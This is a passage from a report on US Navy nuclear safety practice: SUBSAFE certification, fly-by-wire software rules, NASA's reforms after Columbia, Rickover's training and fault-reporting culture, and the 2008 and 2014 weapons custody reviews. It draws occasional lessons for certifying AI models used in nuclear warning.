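3. **Installation.** Workers follow written instructions. Each weld, assembly step and inspection leaves a signed record.
4. **Re-entry control.** After the first inspection before testing, nobody may disturb the valve without formal permission. If a mechanic later opens it to replace a seal, the yard must plan the job, record it, test the result and have an independent person review the paperwork. Only then does the valve count as certified again.
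5. **Audit.** Government inspectors at the yard audit the finished section of the ship, and the safety office then does its own audit. For a few critical parts, auditors trace the whole history. They ask who installed the valve, who inspected it, whether both were qualified, who witnessed the test and where the metal came from.
6. **Certificate.** The final audit takes place four to six weeks before the crew rehearses operating the ship at the pier. The builder must resolve the serious findings before that rehearsal. Sea trials follow, and the admiral in charge of submarine construction then certifies the ship for unrestricted operations, after consulting the technical authority and the safety office.
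7. **Service.** The crew and the yards repeat certain inspections at fixed intervals for the rest of the ship's life. If they miss one, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive.

The safety office also audits the yards themselves, to find out whether their procedures are capable of producing work that it can certify.

Much of the system's strength comes from re-entry control, in which engineers check a part again after someone works on it, even if it was safe before. They do not have to recertify the whole ship, because they know which part the mechanic touched and what it connects to.

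Audits are weakest where they rely on the records being honest. In 2021 a former metallurgy director at the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying strength and toughness results for steel castings used in Navy submarines. The falsification had gone on for about three decades. An auditor who traced one of those castings to its origin would have found complete paperwork with false numbers. Auditors can guard against this better by retesting some of the metal than by reading more records.

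A certificate also shows only that people met the requirements, not that the requirements were right. For the requirements themselves, the Navy relies on its experience with earlier submarines.

### Software that steers the ship

In older submarines, sailors moved the rudder and diving planes through hydraulic controls. On the Seawolf class, which entered service in 1997, a computer drives them, but the crew can disconnect it and return to purely hydraulic control. The later Virginia class was the first to rely primarily on this "fly-by-wire" steering. A software fault could now send a submarine too deep even if no valve in the hull failed.

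The Navy therefore had to decide how to certify software. According to NASA, a working group studied how the code interacted with the systems that SUBSAFE protects, particularly steering and diving. It wrote ten rules about critical functions such as flood control, manoeuvring and the emergency blowing of ballast tanks. The overarching rule was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine from the crew. On the Seawolf class, the hydraulic fallback provides a physical way to keep that rule. For the Virginia class, NASA reported the rule but not how it is kept. The Navy has since written a separate requirements manual for fly-by-wire ship control systems.

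The evidence comes mostly from the shipbuilder, Electric Boat, and its suppliers. The Navy's specification for the whole ship contained little about software, so Electric Boat's engineers broke it down by component and specified what the software in each had to do. Suppliers had to provide a development plan, a hazard analysis and test results, and Electric Boat stationed its own software staff with them. Safety specialists joined every peer review. Engineers worked out which combinations of faults could cause each hazard, and reanalysed the requirements and design after any change.

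Navy laboratories independently checked the critical code, but they did so as part of the ship-control team and did not report to anyone above it. After programmers tested the separate units of code, engineers ran the software on the real hardware to verify that it met the requirements.

Several of these steps work only if engineers can inspect the code against a specification:

| Requirement | What it presupposes |
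|---|---|
| A specification for each component | Engineers can write down the correct behaviour in advance |
| Peer review and the independent check | A reviewer can read the design and code and see whether they meet the specification |
| Unit tests | The software divides into parts with separate jobs |
| New analysis after a change | Engineers can tell which functions the change could affect |
| Hazard analysis of the ship | No readable code, only knowledge of what could go wrong at sea |
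| Tests on the real hardware | No readable code, but tests that resemble real use |
| Crew control | No readable code, but a crew that notices the fault in time and has another way to steer |

The first four rows show why a machine-learned model would be hard to certify this way. The other three would apply to any software, but the Navy never meant them to be enough on their own.

NASA saw this programme at an early stage. It called the Navy's software controls "evolving", and the Navy was still writing up a survey of how the aviation industry handles the same problem. The team also warned that Electric Boat's software assurance was vulnerable to staff changes. Naval Reactors' own software and the question of mechanical overrides and backups were left for later talks. The second report therefore describes in detail how the office approves hardware such as pumps, but gives little information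 on how it approves software.

### What NASA copied after Columbia

Columbia broke up because insulating foam had hit its wing during launch and damaged the heat shield. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem, although the shuttle's requirements did not allow any foam loss that could hit the shuttle. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing but did not get them. The Columbia board found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

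The board also counted 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. The benchmarking team had seen the same practice inside NASA. NASA wrote that it treated requirements as goals, expected designers to miss some of them and let the programme manager, who was also responsible for cost and schedule, sign the waivers.

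The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements and all waivers, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. This was close to the SUBSAFE model. The benchmarking team had sketched something similar, in which a project manager, a technical authority and a safety authority would each hold a veto. But it noted that each additional veto weakens the manager's authority and makes it harder to hold the manager accountable for the result. The team also suggested a technical "court of appeal" to hear engineering judgments not fully supported by data. The engineers worried about Columbia's wing had been in that position because they lacked the pictures that would have given them the data.

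Some of the borrowing was simple. In a December news release, NASA (2003) announced that it and the Naval Sea Systems Command would take part in each other's engineering investigations. SpaceNews' *NASA and the U.S. Navy signed a Memorandum of Agreement* reported that they also agreed to share information about suppliers. NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center, which does independent tests and analysis for NASA projects.

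The technical authority proved harder to copy. In 2005 NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists known as warrant holders. A year later, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency dropped the warrants and moved the authority to engineering, safety and medical officials who work mostly through its field centres. Those officials can still take a disagreement up a chain separate from the project's, but NASA gave up the central body that the board had in mind.

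The shuttles flew 22 more missions, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss is about two in three. Engineers had also changed the tank's foam, and crews now inspected the heat shield in orbit, which could also have helped prevent another loss.

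NASA also had to work with a shuttle that was already built. A new authority could change who signed the waivers, but it could not make a finished spacecraft meet requirements that its designers had missed. The Navy also had submarines in service when SUBSAFE began, but it could keep them in shallower water until the yards had corrected them. NASA could not make re-entry gentler for a shuttle that still needed repairs. Staff who found a fault in an AI model already used in nuclear warning would have an option like the Navy's only if they had kept the older software running and stayed in practice with it.

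## Insider accounts of training, reporting and questioning

Even with approved designs and certified valves, a crew must decide what to do when a gauge gives a strange reading. Most of what outsiders know about how Naval Reactors prepares people for such decisions comes from insiders, including the admiral who built the programme, an officer who worked for him and scholars who had served in the navy.

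The best-known scholarly account is *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995) by Paul Bierly and J.C. Spender, a case study of the nuclear submarine. A podcast episode about the article, Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability*, introduces both as qualified nuclear officers with the US Navy. The article mentions only their naval service. They drew on that experience to analyze a single organization, which they chose because it had succeeded.

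Bierly and Spender tried to solve a problem Perrow had raised. Tight coupling calls for central direction and rules learned in advance, while interactive complexity calls for letting the person reading the gauge investigate freely. Perrow thought no organization could fully meet both needs.

Their answer was a shared culture, much as Weick had suggested for other organizations. If everyone on board has the same habits and knowledge of the plant, headquarters can write the rules and still trust a young sailor to notice problems the rules don't cover. Culture and formal structure also reinforce each other. For example, regular exams teach people what the organization values, and those who share these values follow procedures when nobody is checking.

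The claim that a strong culture explains the good safety record is plausible but hard to test on one case. Anyone who infers the culture from the record cannot then use the culture to explain the record. The claim is more useful when it refers to practices an observer could check, and Rickover described many such practices.

### Rickover's principles

On May 24, 1979, eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover explained to a House subcommittee how he ran the programme (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He declined to judge the accident before the facts were known, and spent most of the written statement on selecting and training operators. Hendrie (1979), writing as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, singled out the part on training in a short thank-you letter, which did not amount to an assessment.

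That September, Rickover set out nine principles in a new magazine for government managers. *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* (Yang, 2025) reprints the essay. He wrote that people should treat a job as their own and as permanent, and that one identifiable person should be responsible for the whole programme. Managers should attend to details, set priorities, work hard and get regular reports in plain English directly from key staff. Somebody independent should check everyone's work, including the manager's. Important decisions should be in writing, so that successors can learn the reasons for them. Managers should also face facts instead of hoping that things will work out.

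Rickover doubted that anyone could learn this from a list. He told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships had serious engineering problems. The admiral asked for a copy of one procedure that Rickover used to identify faulty equipment, but it did not help. Rickover argued that every element depended on the others, so outsiders could not adopt the parts they liked and leave out the hard ones. If he was right, a nuclear warning centre would gain little by copying the Navy's reporting rules alone. But his claim is very hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failed copy on whichever part was missing.

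The crews' good record also depends partly on the reactor plant's design. The Rickover statement calls for large margins, time to respond, and systems simple enough to need as little automatic control as possible, with operators controlling most of the plant directly.

### From interview to outside examination

In the early 1960s, three staff members interviewed each officer candidate before Rickover did and had to write their assessments without comparing notes, according to a former deputy manager of the programme in an account for the U.S. Naval Institute. They looked for hard work, technical interest, commitment to the Navy and reasoning ability beyond a good memory. Rickover wanted candid answers and disliked candidates who told him what they thought he wanted to hear. One young officer turned the programme down in his interview because he planned to study in Switzerland. A few days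 later he came back and asked to join. Rickover threw him out, but two days later the officer learned that he had a place.

The director still interviewed every officer candidate when NASA studied the programme in 2003. Enlisted recruits did not need this interview, but in 1979 they did need a high school diploma, a year of algebra and good aptitude test results. Anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy could never operate a naval reactor again, however well they performed afterwards.

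Operators then followed the path that Rickover described to the subcommittee:

| Stage | Duration in 1979 | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power School | 6 months, with about 700 hours in class | A two-hour exam about every ten days and a four-hour final, with no multiple-choice questions |
| Prototype reactor on land | 26 weeks | Learning about 60 systems, collecting about 1,000 instructors' signatures, standing supervised watches and passing written and oral exams |
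| Qualification on board | 3 to 6 months for an officer, and from days to months for each enlisted post | Learning the ship's own plant, standing training watches and passing more exams |

At the prototype, students traced the pipes through the hull by hand and then drew the systems from memory. At one site, officers spent about 70 percent of their training watches at the posts of the enlisted sailors they would later supervise. Before an officer qualified, three examiners observed a complete watch, and all three had to pass it. Qualified students stood watches for the rest of the course without an instructor beside them.

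Rickover insisted that students train on a real reactor because instructors could undo a mistake on a simulator by resetting a switch. He thought that students who trained on simulators would come to expect their mistakes to have no consequences. Staff in a nuclear warning centre cannot avoid simulators, since they can practise for an attack only by simulating one.

About 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted students failed academically during the year of school and prototype training. These old figures show that instructors were willing to fail people the programme had already selected carefully, but they do not measure how much more safely the graduates operated reactors than those who failed would have.

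Training continued at sea. In 2003, according to NASA, most ships gave all their nuclear operators a written exam at least once a month, and operators had to requalify every two years. The captain, second-in-command and engineer were exempt, but they supervised the training and taught much of it. Once a year, an outside team, the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, tested the crew over two or three days. Its four to seven members, including one or two former commanding officers, gave the whole engineering department written exams, inspected its records, questioned some of the sailors and watched the crew respond to simulated faults.

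The board reported to the ship's superiors and also to Naval Reactors, so neither had to rely on the captain's opinion of the crew. But a crew can prepare for a three-day visit, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it performs on an ordinary night at sea. Written exams can also mislead, and the Navy has caught some crews cheating on them.

### How a small fault becomes a lesson

Naval Reactors requires ships to report departures from normal operation, including any failure of equipment or people to perform as expected. Even a problem with paperwork or training can lead to a report. Headquarters engineers review each report, and the director receives a copy.

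GAO's 1991 review is the best public evidence of how low the reporting threshold is. Nine prototype reactors on land had produced 12,000 reports since they started operating, or about one per reactor per week if they had run for an average of 25 years each. GAO's team read more than 1,700 of the reports. NASA noted that most described insignificant events such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. Naval Reactors does not publish the equivalent figure for ships.

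The programme sorts problems into three levels. After an incident, the most serious level, the captain must send a written report directly to the director. A near miss usually gets a formal management review. Crews must also investigate minor deficiencies that do not require a report to headquarters, and the examining board later reads their findings.

When something goes wrong, the people involved meet quickly for what the Navy calls a critique. They establish what happened and decide on short-term fixes, and the rules require them to look for facts rather than someone to blame. After the most serious events, senior managers usually hold another meeting about the underlying causes. They often find more than one, and they classify each as a problem with procedures, material, personnel or design. The ship then proposes a way to prevent a repeat, other ships receive the report, and somebody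 later checks whether the remedy worked.

Captains also write to the director about their propulsion plants every three months, or monthly during long maintenance periods. Engineers use the lessons to update the technical requirements, and they write "Why?" documents that record the reasons for technical decisions. These documents should stop a successor from removing a safeguard whose purpose nobody remembers.

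Naval Reactors teaches future captains to take small problems seriously. In one course, an instructor lectures on radioactivity in megacuries, a unit for very large amounts. A second instructor then uses picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller. The lesson is that people who control the picocuries will not have to deal with megacuries.

This approach draws on H.W. Heinrich, an early twentieth-century safety engineer who studied industrial accidents. Heinrich found about 29 minor accidents and 300 near misses for every major accident, and thought that similar human errors caused all three. If he was right, an organization that reduces its small errors should also have fewer major accidents. The director of Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy office responsible for the Trident missile system, relied on Heinrich's idea in a talk that appears in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine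 Technology Symposium Preventing High Consequence Events*.

However, the same talk includes the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which had received an industry safety award shortly before it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. An organization can apparently do well on everyday safety and still have a disaster with different causes. Reporting small faults works best for faults that would otherwise recur, and it offers less protection against Perrow's normal accidents, in which the combination of faults is new.

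### Questioning within strict procedures

A "questioning attitude" means that everyone on watch has a duty to doubt readings, orders and assumptions, and to say so. Submariners use the term "forceful backup" for a junior's duty to correct a senior who is making a mistake, and to persist until the senior deals with the problem. Neither phrase appears in Rickover's nine principles. He wanted independent checks on everyone, but most of the checks he described to Congress came from instructors, inspectors and headquarters, not from juniors.

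Sailors can fulfil both duties and still follow procedures strictly, as long as they stop and say so when they think a step is wrong, and do not invent a different one. Admiral Bowman gave NASA a similar rule: people must follow the procedure exactly and, if it does not fit the conditions they find, stop work until someone has revised it. In an emergency there may be no time to stop, so crews practise their responses in frequent drills.

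Juniors can question an order usefully only if they understand the plant. When a student at a prototype reactor was about to start a pump, the instructor would ask what each step was for, what would happen if the student skipped it, and what else in the plant it would affect. Rickover wanted operators to know why they were doing something as well as how to do it.

The missile director described how following a written procedure led to an Air Force crash. In 2006 a B-2 bomber on Guam failed a check before take-off. The ground crew and a contractor found a sound way around the problem, but they did not tell their supervisors or the crews who maintained the other B-2s. Two years later a new crew had the same problem and followed the procedure as written. The pilots and the bomber's computer then received a false airspeed, and the bomber stalled just after take-off. The pilots ejected safely,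 but the Air Force lost a $1.4 billion aircraft. Strict compliance is safe only if people report faults in the procedures and someone corrects them.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, the chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed national habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. The director recognized some of these as potential problems at Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy's missile organization, and had its staff study 12 disasters. They found 22 human weaknesses, including subordinates' failure to speak up to their leaders.

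The director's admission deserves more weight than praise from an official would, because the director had nothing obvious to gain by making it. The study of disasters is weaker evidence, because organizations that avoided disaster may have had the same weaknesses, and the Naval Submarine League talk mentions no comparison with those organizations.

### An abnormal reading on watch

Suppose two gauges for the same coolant temperature on a submerged missile submarine differ by a few degrees. Both readings are within limits and no alarm has sounded. The reactor operator suspects a bad gauge but does not assume it. If the water really is hotter, other instruments should also have changed, so the operator checks those and then tells the engineering officer of the watch, who repeats the report aloud to confirm it. Until they know more, they treat the higher reading as the true one.

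The officer is busy and tells the operator to log the difference and carry on. The operator has to provide forceful backup, and points out that the gap has grown since the last log entry. The officer looks again and opens the procedure for a failed gauge. That procedure covers a gauge that has stopped working, not one that is slowly drifting, so rather than try to make it fit, the officer calls the ship's engineer, who informs the captain.

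A technician opens the panel while a second person checks each step, and they find a loose connection. Maintenance records show that someone worked in that panel three days earlier. The reactor was never in danger, but the crew holds a critique anyway. The earlier technician had followed the maintenance procedure, but it did not require a test afterwards, so the crew lists the procedure as a cause.

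The captain reports the fault to Naval Reactors. A missile submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so a non-urgent report may have to wait until the patrol ends. Engineers ashore look for similar reports from other ships. If they decide to add a test to the procedure, the change goes through the concurrence process, and a crew may try it before the whole fleet adopts it.

The crew was able to resolve the operator's doubt because it could check a second gauge, other instruments that should agree with it, and a record of who had opened the panel.

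### Fear, overwork and rote obedience

Rickover's interviews made him many enemies among senior officers. A submariner he rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine. Critics objected that one engineering officer, who had never commanded a submarine, had so much power over others' careers. As stories of his rudeness spread, Rickover had another officer sit in on the interviews to guard against false accounts by rejected candidates.

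In the U.S. Naval Institute article, the former deputy manager replied that the programme could not risk a mistake, because one serious reactor accident might have ended nuclear propulsion in the Navy. He also argued that interviews caught people whom the Navy's personnel reports had overrated. One candidate for second-in-command of the carrier USS Enterprise had outstanding reports, but all three interviewers thought him unsuitable. When the deputy manager telephoned an officer who had written one of the reports, the officer admitted he had seen too little of the man to judge him and did not think highly of what he had seen.

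That is a good argument for interviewing people, but it doesn't justify frightening them. A harsh interview may help identify people who will stand up to an angry captain, but fear of a powerful admiral can discourage people from passing on bad news. Captains know that the director will read their incident reports, so they have a reason to investigate a fault thoroughly but also to hope that it falls below the reporting threshold. Critiques that avoid blame reduce this temptation only if sailors believe that the Navy won't punish them later for what they admit.

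Officers have also complained of overwork, and the Rickover statement suggests why. Students at the prototypes spent 12 hours a day at the site for the first five weeks, then worked at least 60 hours a week on rotating shifts. Rickover answered that nothing could replace hard work. His answer does not address the risk that a tired operator will miss a change in a gauge, though it may be true of learning how a reactor works.

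L. David Marquet, who took command of the attack submarine USS Santa Fe in 1999, described the danger of rote obedience in the memoir *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012). Marquet had trained for a different submarine and did not know the Santa Fe well. During a drill with the reactor shut down, while the submarine was running on a small electric motor, Marquet ordered "ahead two-thirds". The officer of the deck repeated the order, and the sailor at the helm then explained that the motor had no such setting. The officer had known this but passed the order on because it came from the captain. Marquet later had officers announce what they intended to do instead of waiting for orders, which gave others a chance to object.

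The programme's training is meant to prevent this, with essay questions in exams and instructors who keep asking why. But the officer on the Santa Fe had the necessary knowledge and lacked only the habit of using it to contradict his captain, which a written exam tests poorly.

### What the witnesses cannot show

Most of these witnesses built the system or did well in it. The students who failed and the candidates Rickover rejected have had much less influence on how its history is told. Former officers also have reason to be loyal, since their own reputations depend partly on the programme's. Secrecy prevents them from publishing much of the evidence that might support or contradict their accounts.

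They also disagree about what mattered most. The former deputy manager stressed selection, Bierly and Spender stressed culture, and Rickover said no single element was the key. All of them were explaining a success they already knew about, and none could remove one practice to see whether accidents followed. The US Navy also did not run a comparison group of reactors without these practices. Other navies trained their crews differently, but they also had different reactors, shipyards and budgets.

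Rickover's critics wanted him to set academic standards, admit everyone who met them and let the training eliminate the unsuitable ones. He refused, because he believed that some candidates could pass every exam and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor. Since the candidates he rejected never got the chance, nobody knows how often he was right. If he had tried the critics' approach with a single class while still recording his opinion of each candidate, the Navy could later have compared the officers he would have rejected with the rest.

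## Official reviews of missile submarines and their weapons

Naval reactors had no comparison group, but the Navy's nuclear weapons have a rough one in the US Air Force, which keeps similar weapons under the same Defense Department rules. The department reviewed both services in 2008 and again in 2014. A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, wrote the fullest public comparison, the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which favoured the Navy.

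That result concerns the custody of weapons, which is easy to confuse with the safety of reactors. A submarine with a perfect reactor record could still carry a missile that someone had damaged or miscounted. Reactor operators' long training does not cover missiles.

### Who looks after the missiles

Strategic Systems Programs does for the Trident missile roughly what Naval Reactors does for the reactor. It buys, tests and maintains the missiles and the equipment that launches them. It also runs the two shore facilities, at Bangor in Washington State and Kings Bay in Georgia, where workers store missiles and load them into submarines. Britain builds its own missile submarines and warheads but gets its Tridents from the same office.

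The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs (SSP) was responsible for more than 5,200 people in 2013, according to the Naval Inspector General's *NAVINSGEN Command Inspection of SSP* (2013). The inspectors noted that SSP relies on successful test flights to prove that its missiles are accurate and reliable. Those flights test whether the weapons will always work when ordered, which is the "always" half of the always/never demand. Custody has no such clear test, so the Navy relies on inspections and on choosing people carefully. Commanders decide who is trustworthy enough for nuclear duties, with advice from medical staff. Navy inspectors must check each nuclear unit at least every 18 months.

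The crew has custody of the weapons at sea. The Blue and Gold crews alternate, and the incoming crew must be ready to sail soon after the handover. It cannot practise on the submarine while the other crew is on patrol, so it depends on training centres ashore.

### The ladder at Bangor

The best-known accident in this system happened at Bangor in November 2003. The Navy did not announce it, and the press first reported it the following March, based on unofficial accounts. According to these accounts, a crew was unloading a Trident missile from USS Georgia. Someone climbed down a ladder into the launch tube to attach a hoist, and the crew then took a break, leaving the ladder in place. When they raised the missile, the ladder cut a hole about nine inches long in its nose cone and came within inches of a warhead.

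The Navy confirmed much less. It had removed the facility's commander, Captain Keith Lyles, in December 2003, citing a loss of confidence. Following its usual policy, it would not say whether the missile carried warheads. Press reports said the facility had failed an inspection and stopped handling missiles for about nine weeks. The Schlesinger task force reported that two of the submarine force's 26 weapons inspections in 2003 ended in failure, which is consistent with the press reports, but its figures don't identify the units.

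A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, because a warhead must first go through an arming sequence. A fire or blast that scattered plutonium was a more realistic danger. In 1990 a congressional panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell had warned that Trident warheads sit close to a rocket motor and contain a more sensitive explosive than some other US warheads.

If the press accounts are right, a forgotten ladder and a missed check caused the accident, and good procedure should prevent both. The Navy's silence is a bigger problem for anyone judging its record, because the accident might still be unknown if nobody had talked to the press, and outsiders cannot tell how many others there have been.

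### Admiral Donald's two investigations

In August 2006 a military warehouse in Utah sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies that arm and fuze the warheads of Minuteman missiles. The warehouse staff believed they were sending helicopter batteries. The assemblies contained no explosives or nuclear material, but they were secret, and Taiwan's forces had them for about 17 months. The supply agency received a report of the discrepancy in January 2007, but nobody resolved it until March 2008.

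The Air Force had already had a worse failure in August 2007, when a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Louisiana without authorization. Defense Secretary Robert Gates therefore brought in an outsider, Admiral Kirkland Donald, then director of Naval Reactors.

*Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008) described a series of small faults. Warehouse staff had not opened boxes that lacked the required markings. Workers reused containers without removing old labels, and one container tagged "empty" held a component. The Air Force could not say exactly how many of the nose-cone assemblies it had.

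Donald blamed the deeper problems of scattered authority, weak self-criticism and declining expertise. Four commands disagreed about who was responsible for keeping the land-based missiles in working order. One command had cut $25 million a year from engineering support, a fifth of the total, without a detailed review of the risks. Only half of the 22 senior commanders in the relevant units had a background in missiles.

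These problems are close to the opposite of what Naval Reactors teaches, and 15 of Donald's 20 investigators came from Naval Reactors, so they were likely to notice that the Air Force had no single technical authority and no formal critiques. The facts are well supported, since an Air Force team sent to the Utah depot confirmed them there and found more. The diagnosis is less certain, because the investigators did not audit the Navy to see whether it had the same faults. Gates acknowledged this in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), where he also announced the resignations of the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general. The Air Force later took action against 15 officers, including six generals, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*.

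Donald recommended that the Navy check itself against his findings. The Navy's missile office and the managers of the nuclear Tomahawk, a cruise missile for attack submarines, did so, and Donald reviewed their work. In August 2008 he judged the Navy's control of its nuclear weapons satisfactory overall but found ten areas that needed significant improvement. Supervision was too loose in places, and staffing was poorly managed. The Tomahawk's managers had missed serious problems in their own programme, and parts of the Navy's supply system handled classified material badly.

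The Navy also had lapses in self-criticism and in its supply system, two of the weaknesses behind the Taiwan shipment. These lapses may have done less harm in the Navy because Trident missiles go through two dedicated facilities. The Air Force once had dedicated warehouses for nuclear components too, but it lost them after a 1995 decision to close the base that managed them. If the dedicated facilities explain the difference, organization mattered at least as much as culture.

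### What the Schlesinger task force saw

Gates set up the Schlesinger task force in June 2008. It reported on the Air Force in September and on the rest of the Defense Department in December. It visited only one of the two missile submarine bases, Kings Bay, and drew heavily on Donald's review of the Navy.

The task force concluded that the Navy had stayed committed to its nuclear mission. Air Force units believed that the President and the defense secretary did not care about their work. Submariners believed this too, but their attitude was "we do". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Giving Credit Where Credit is Due* reported that Schlesinger credited the Navy's commitment to high morale and a nuclear mission kept "encapsulated". One group of submarines carried the missiles, and one office supported them.

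The task force also relied on weapons inspections. The Navy's submarine force and its shore facilities had passed 325 of 335 between 1992 and 2008, or 97 percent. A separate body, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, sometimes inspected units alongside a service's own team and sometimes evaluated the team itself:

| Outside check | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inspections over ten years | 71, with no disagreement about the rating | 39, with one disagreement |
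| Routine evaluations of the service's inspectors | 3, with no disagreement | 2, with no disagreement |
| Evaluations ordered after the Minot flight | None listed | 13, with 5 disagreements |

Before the Minot flight, the Air Force's results looked as good as the Navy's. The problems appeared only when the agency closely examined how Air Force inspectors worked, and the Navy's inspectors did not get the same scrutiny. If the Navy's inspectors had been just as unreliable, with a 5-in-13 chance of a disagreement at each evaluation, three evaluations in a row would still have found no disagreements almost a quarter of the time. The 97 percent pass rate therefore depends on inspectors whom outsiders had barely tested.

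The task force also saw "fraying around the edges". Over four years the training centre at Kings Bay had shrunk from about 340 staff to 150. Inspection results had not yet suffered, but submarine commanders thought the centre was near a tipping point. Nobody on the staff overseeing the east coast missile submarines had expertise in strategic weapons.

The worst neglect was in communications. No outside body inspected the readiness of the E-6B aircraft that relay orders to submarines. Their crews had shrunk by 24 percent in 2006, and funding for the programmes that check whether orders get through had fallen by about half since 2000.

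The Navy's commitment did not extend to all its nuclear weapons. Several defense secretaries ordered that the nuclear Tomahawk be kept going until a replacement was ready, but no action followed. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Navy* (2026), chairman Roger Wicker complained that the department had requested no money for a new nuclear cruise missile, although the law required it to. The Navy's good reputation for custody of nuclear weapons comes mainly from the missile submarines and would not automatically extend to ships that have not carried such weapons for decades.

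Donald and the task force both wanted the head of Strategic Systems Programs to have more authority. The task force also suggested a higher rank and a longer term, perhaps six years, based partly on the eight-year term at Naval Reactors. Strategic Systems Programs had therefore earned its good reviews without the long term that admirers of Naval Reactors consider essential. It has since moved closer to the Naval Reactors model. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe had led it for eight years by April 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy's Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026).

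### The 2014 reviews

The next reviews followed another series of embarrassments. *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014) lists Air Force missile officers who cheated on exams, a general who got drunk on an official trip to Russia, and the deputy head of US Strategic Command, who lost his post over a counterfeiting scandal. The deputy head, Vice Admiral Tim Giardina, was a submariner.

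Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews. Madelyn Creedon, a senior Pentagon official, led the internal one with an admiral and a senior enlisted soldier. Two retired commanders, General Larry Welch of the Air Force and Admiral John Harvey of the Navy, wrote the other, the Department of Defense's *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014). They first visited all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and three sites in Europe, and had much wider access to submarines than the Schlesinger task force did. Welch had also reported on submariners' morale in 2008, so the two teams did not start entirely fresh.

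The two reviews largely agreed, as was noted at a 2015 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) found that both services had too many inspections, especially the Air Force. The Navy's main problem was a shortage of shipyard capacity, which put submarine crews under stress. The Navy thus earned credit mostly by comparison with the Air Force, because it had milder forms of the same kinds of trouble.

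Hagel admitted in a U.S. Department of Defense statement that earlier reviews had lacked follow-up. He set up a group of senior leaders to oversee the changes and told the department's analysts to track them. But GAO reported in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) that 91 of the 247 detailed recommendations were still open. The Schlesinger task force's proposal for a single assistant secretary to handle both nuclear policy and nuclear programmes took even longer. Senators welcomed an official in a new post of that kind in April 2026. Staff in a nuclear warning centre who reported a fault in an AI model might face similar delays, because finding a problem does not give anyone the money or authority to fix it.

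### Carrying out a launch order

Good custody prevents theft, loss and accidents, but preventing a launch that the President has not ordered requires further rules. When a coded order arrives, at least two officers decode and authenticate it, and the captain and second-in-command must both agree it is valid. Even then the captain cannot fire alone, because people in different parts of the submarine must each carry out part of the launch procedure.

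For more than thirty years, this agreement among people was the main barrier on board to an unauthorized launch. Other US nuclear weapons had coded locks, but the Navy worried that a lock might stop a cut-off crew from carrying out a real order. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded devices on submarines by 1997, and a crew now also needs information from outside the boat before it can fire. The long record without an unauthorized launch therefore covers both the earlier system and the current one.

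Requiring several people to agree protects against one person who is disloyal or mistaken. It works less well if the others defer to the captain, as the officer on the Santa Fe did when he passed on an impossible order. It offers no protection if they all have the same wrong information.

The crew can check that a launch order is authentic, but not that the attack that prompted it is real. A reactor operator has other instruments to check, but the crew has only the codes, which would match even if the President had reacted to a false alarm. The crew also knows little about events ashore. *41 for Freedom* (Long, 2024), a history by a former submariner, describes Cold War crews on patrol with almost no knowledge of the outside world. In 2008 some captains in port had so little intelligence support that they used public sources to explain the mission to their crews.

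This arrangement exists because, if every crew needed its own proof that a war had begun, an enemy could prevent retaliation by cutting off the news. But it limits the crew's questioning attitude to whether an order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch land-based missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

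### Time to wait

The crew cannot check the warning, but this matters less because submarines do not have to fire quickly. The United States also has about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos whose locations Russia knows. If warheads are on their way, the President can launch those missiles before the warheads arrive or risk losing most of them. Former officials often say the President would have ten minutes or less to decide.

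Submarines hidden at sea can still fire hours or days after a warning, so the President can wait to see whether anything explodes. If the alarm is false, no warheads will arrive, and waiting will show that. Better software might assess a warning a few minutes faster, but hidden submarines can make those minutes much less important.

Several things reduce this benefit. Submarines in port are easy targets. As long as the silos exist, a president may still feel pressure to use the missiles in them. Submarines can fire from closer to their targets than silos can, which leaves the other side less time to check its warning. A surviving submarine is useful only if someone with authority also survives and can reach it. That makes the E-6B aircraft essential, but they belong to the part of the Navy's nuclear force where the 2008 task force found some of the worst neglect.

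### Old boats and a late replacement

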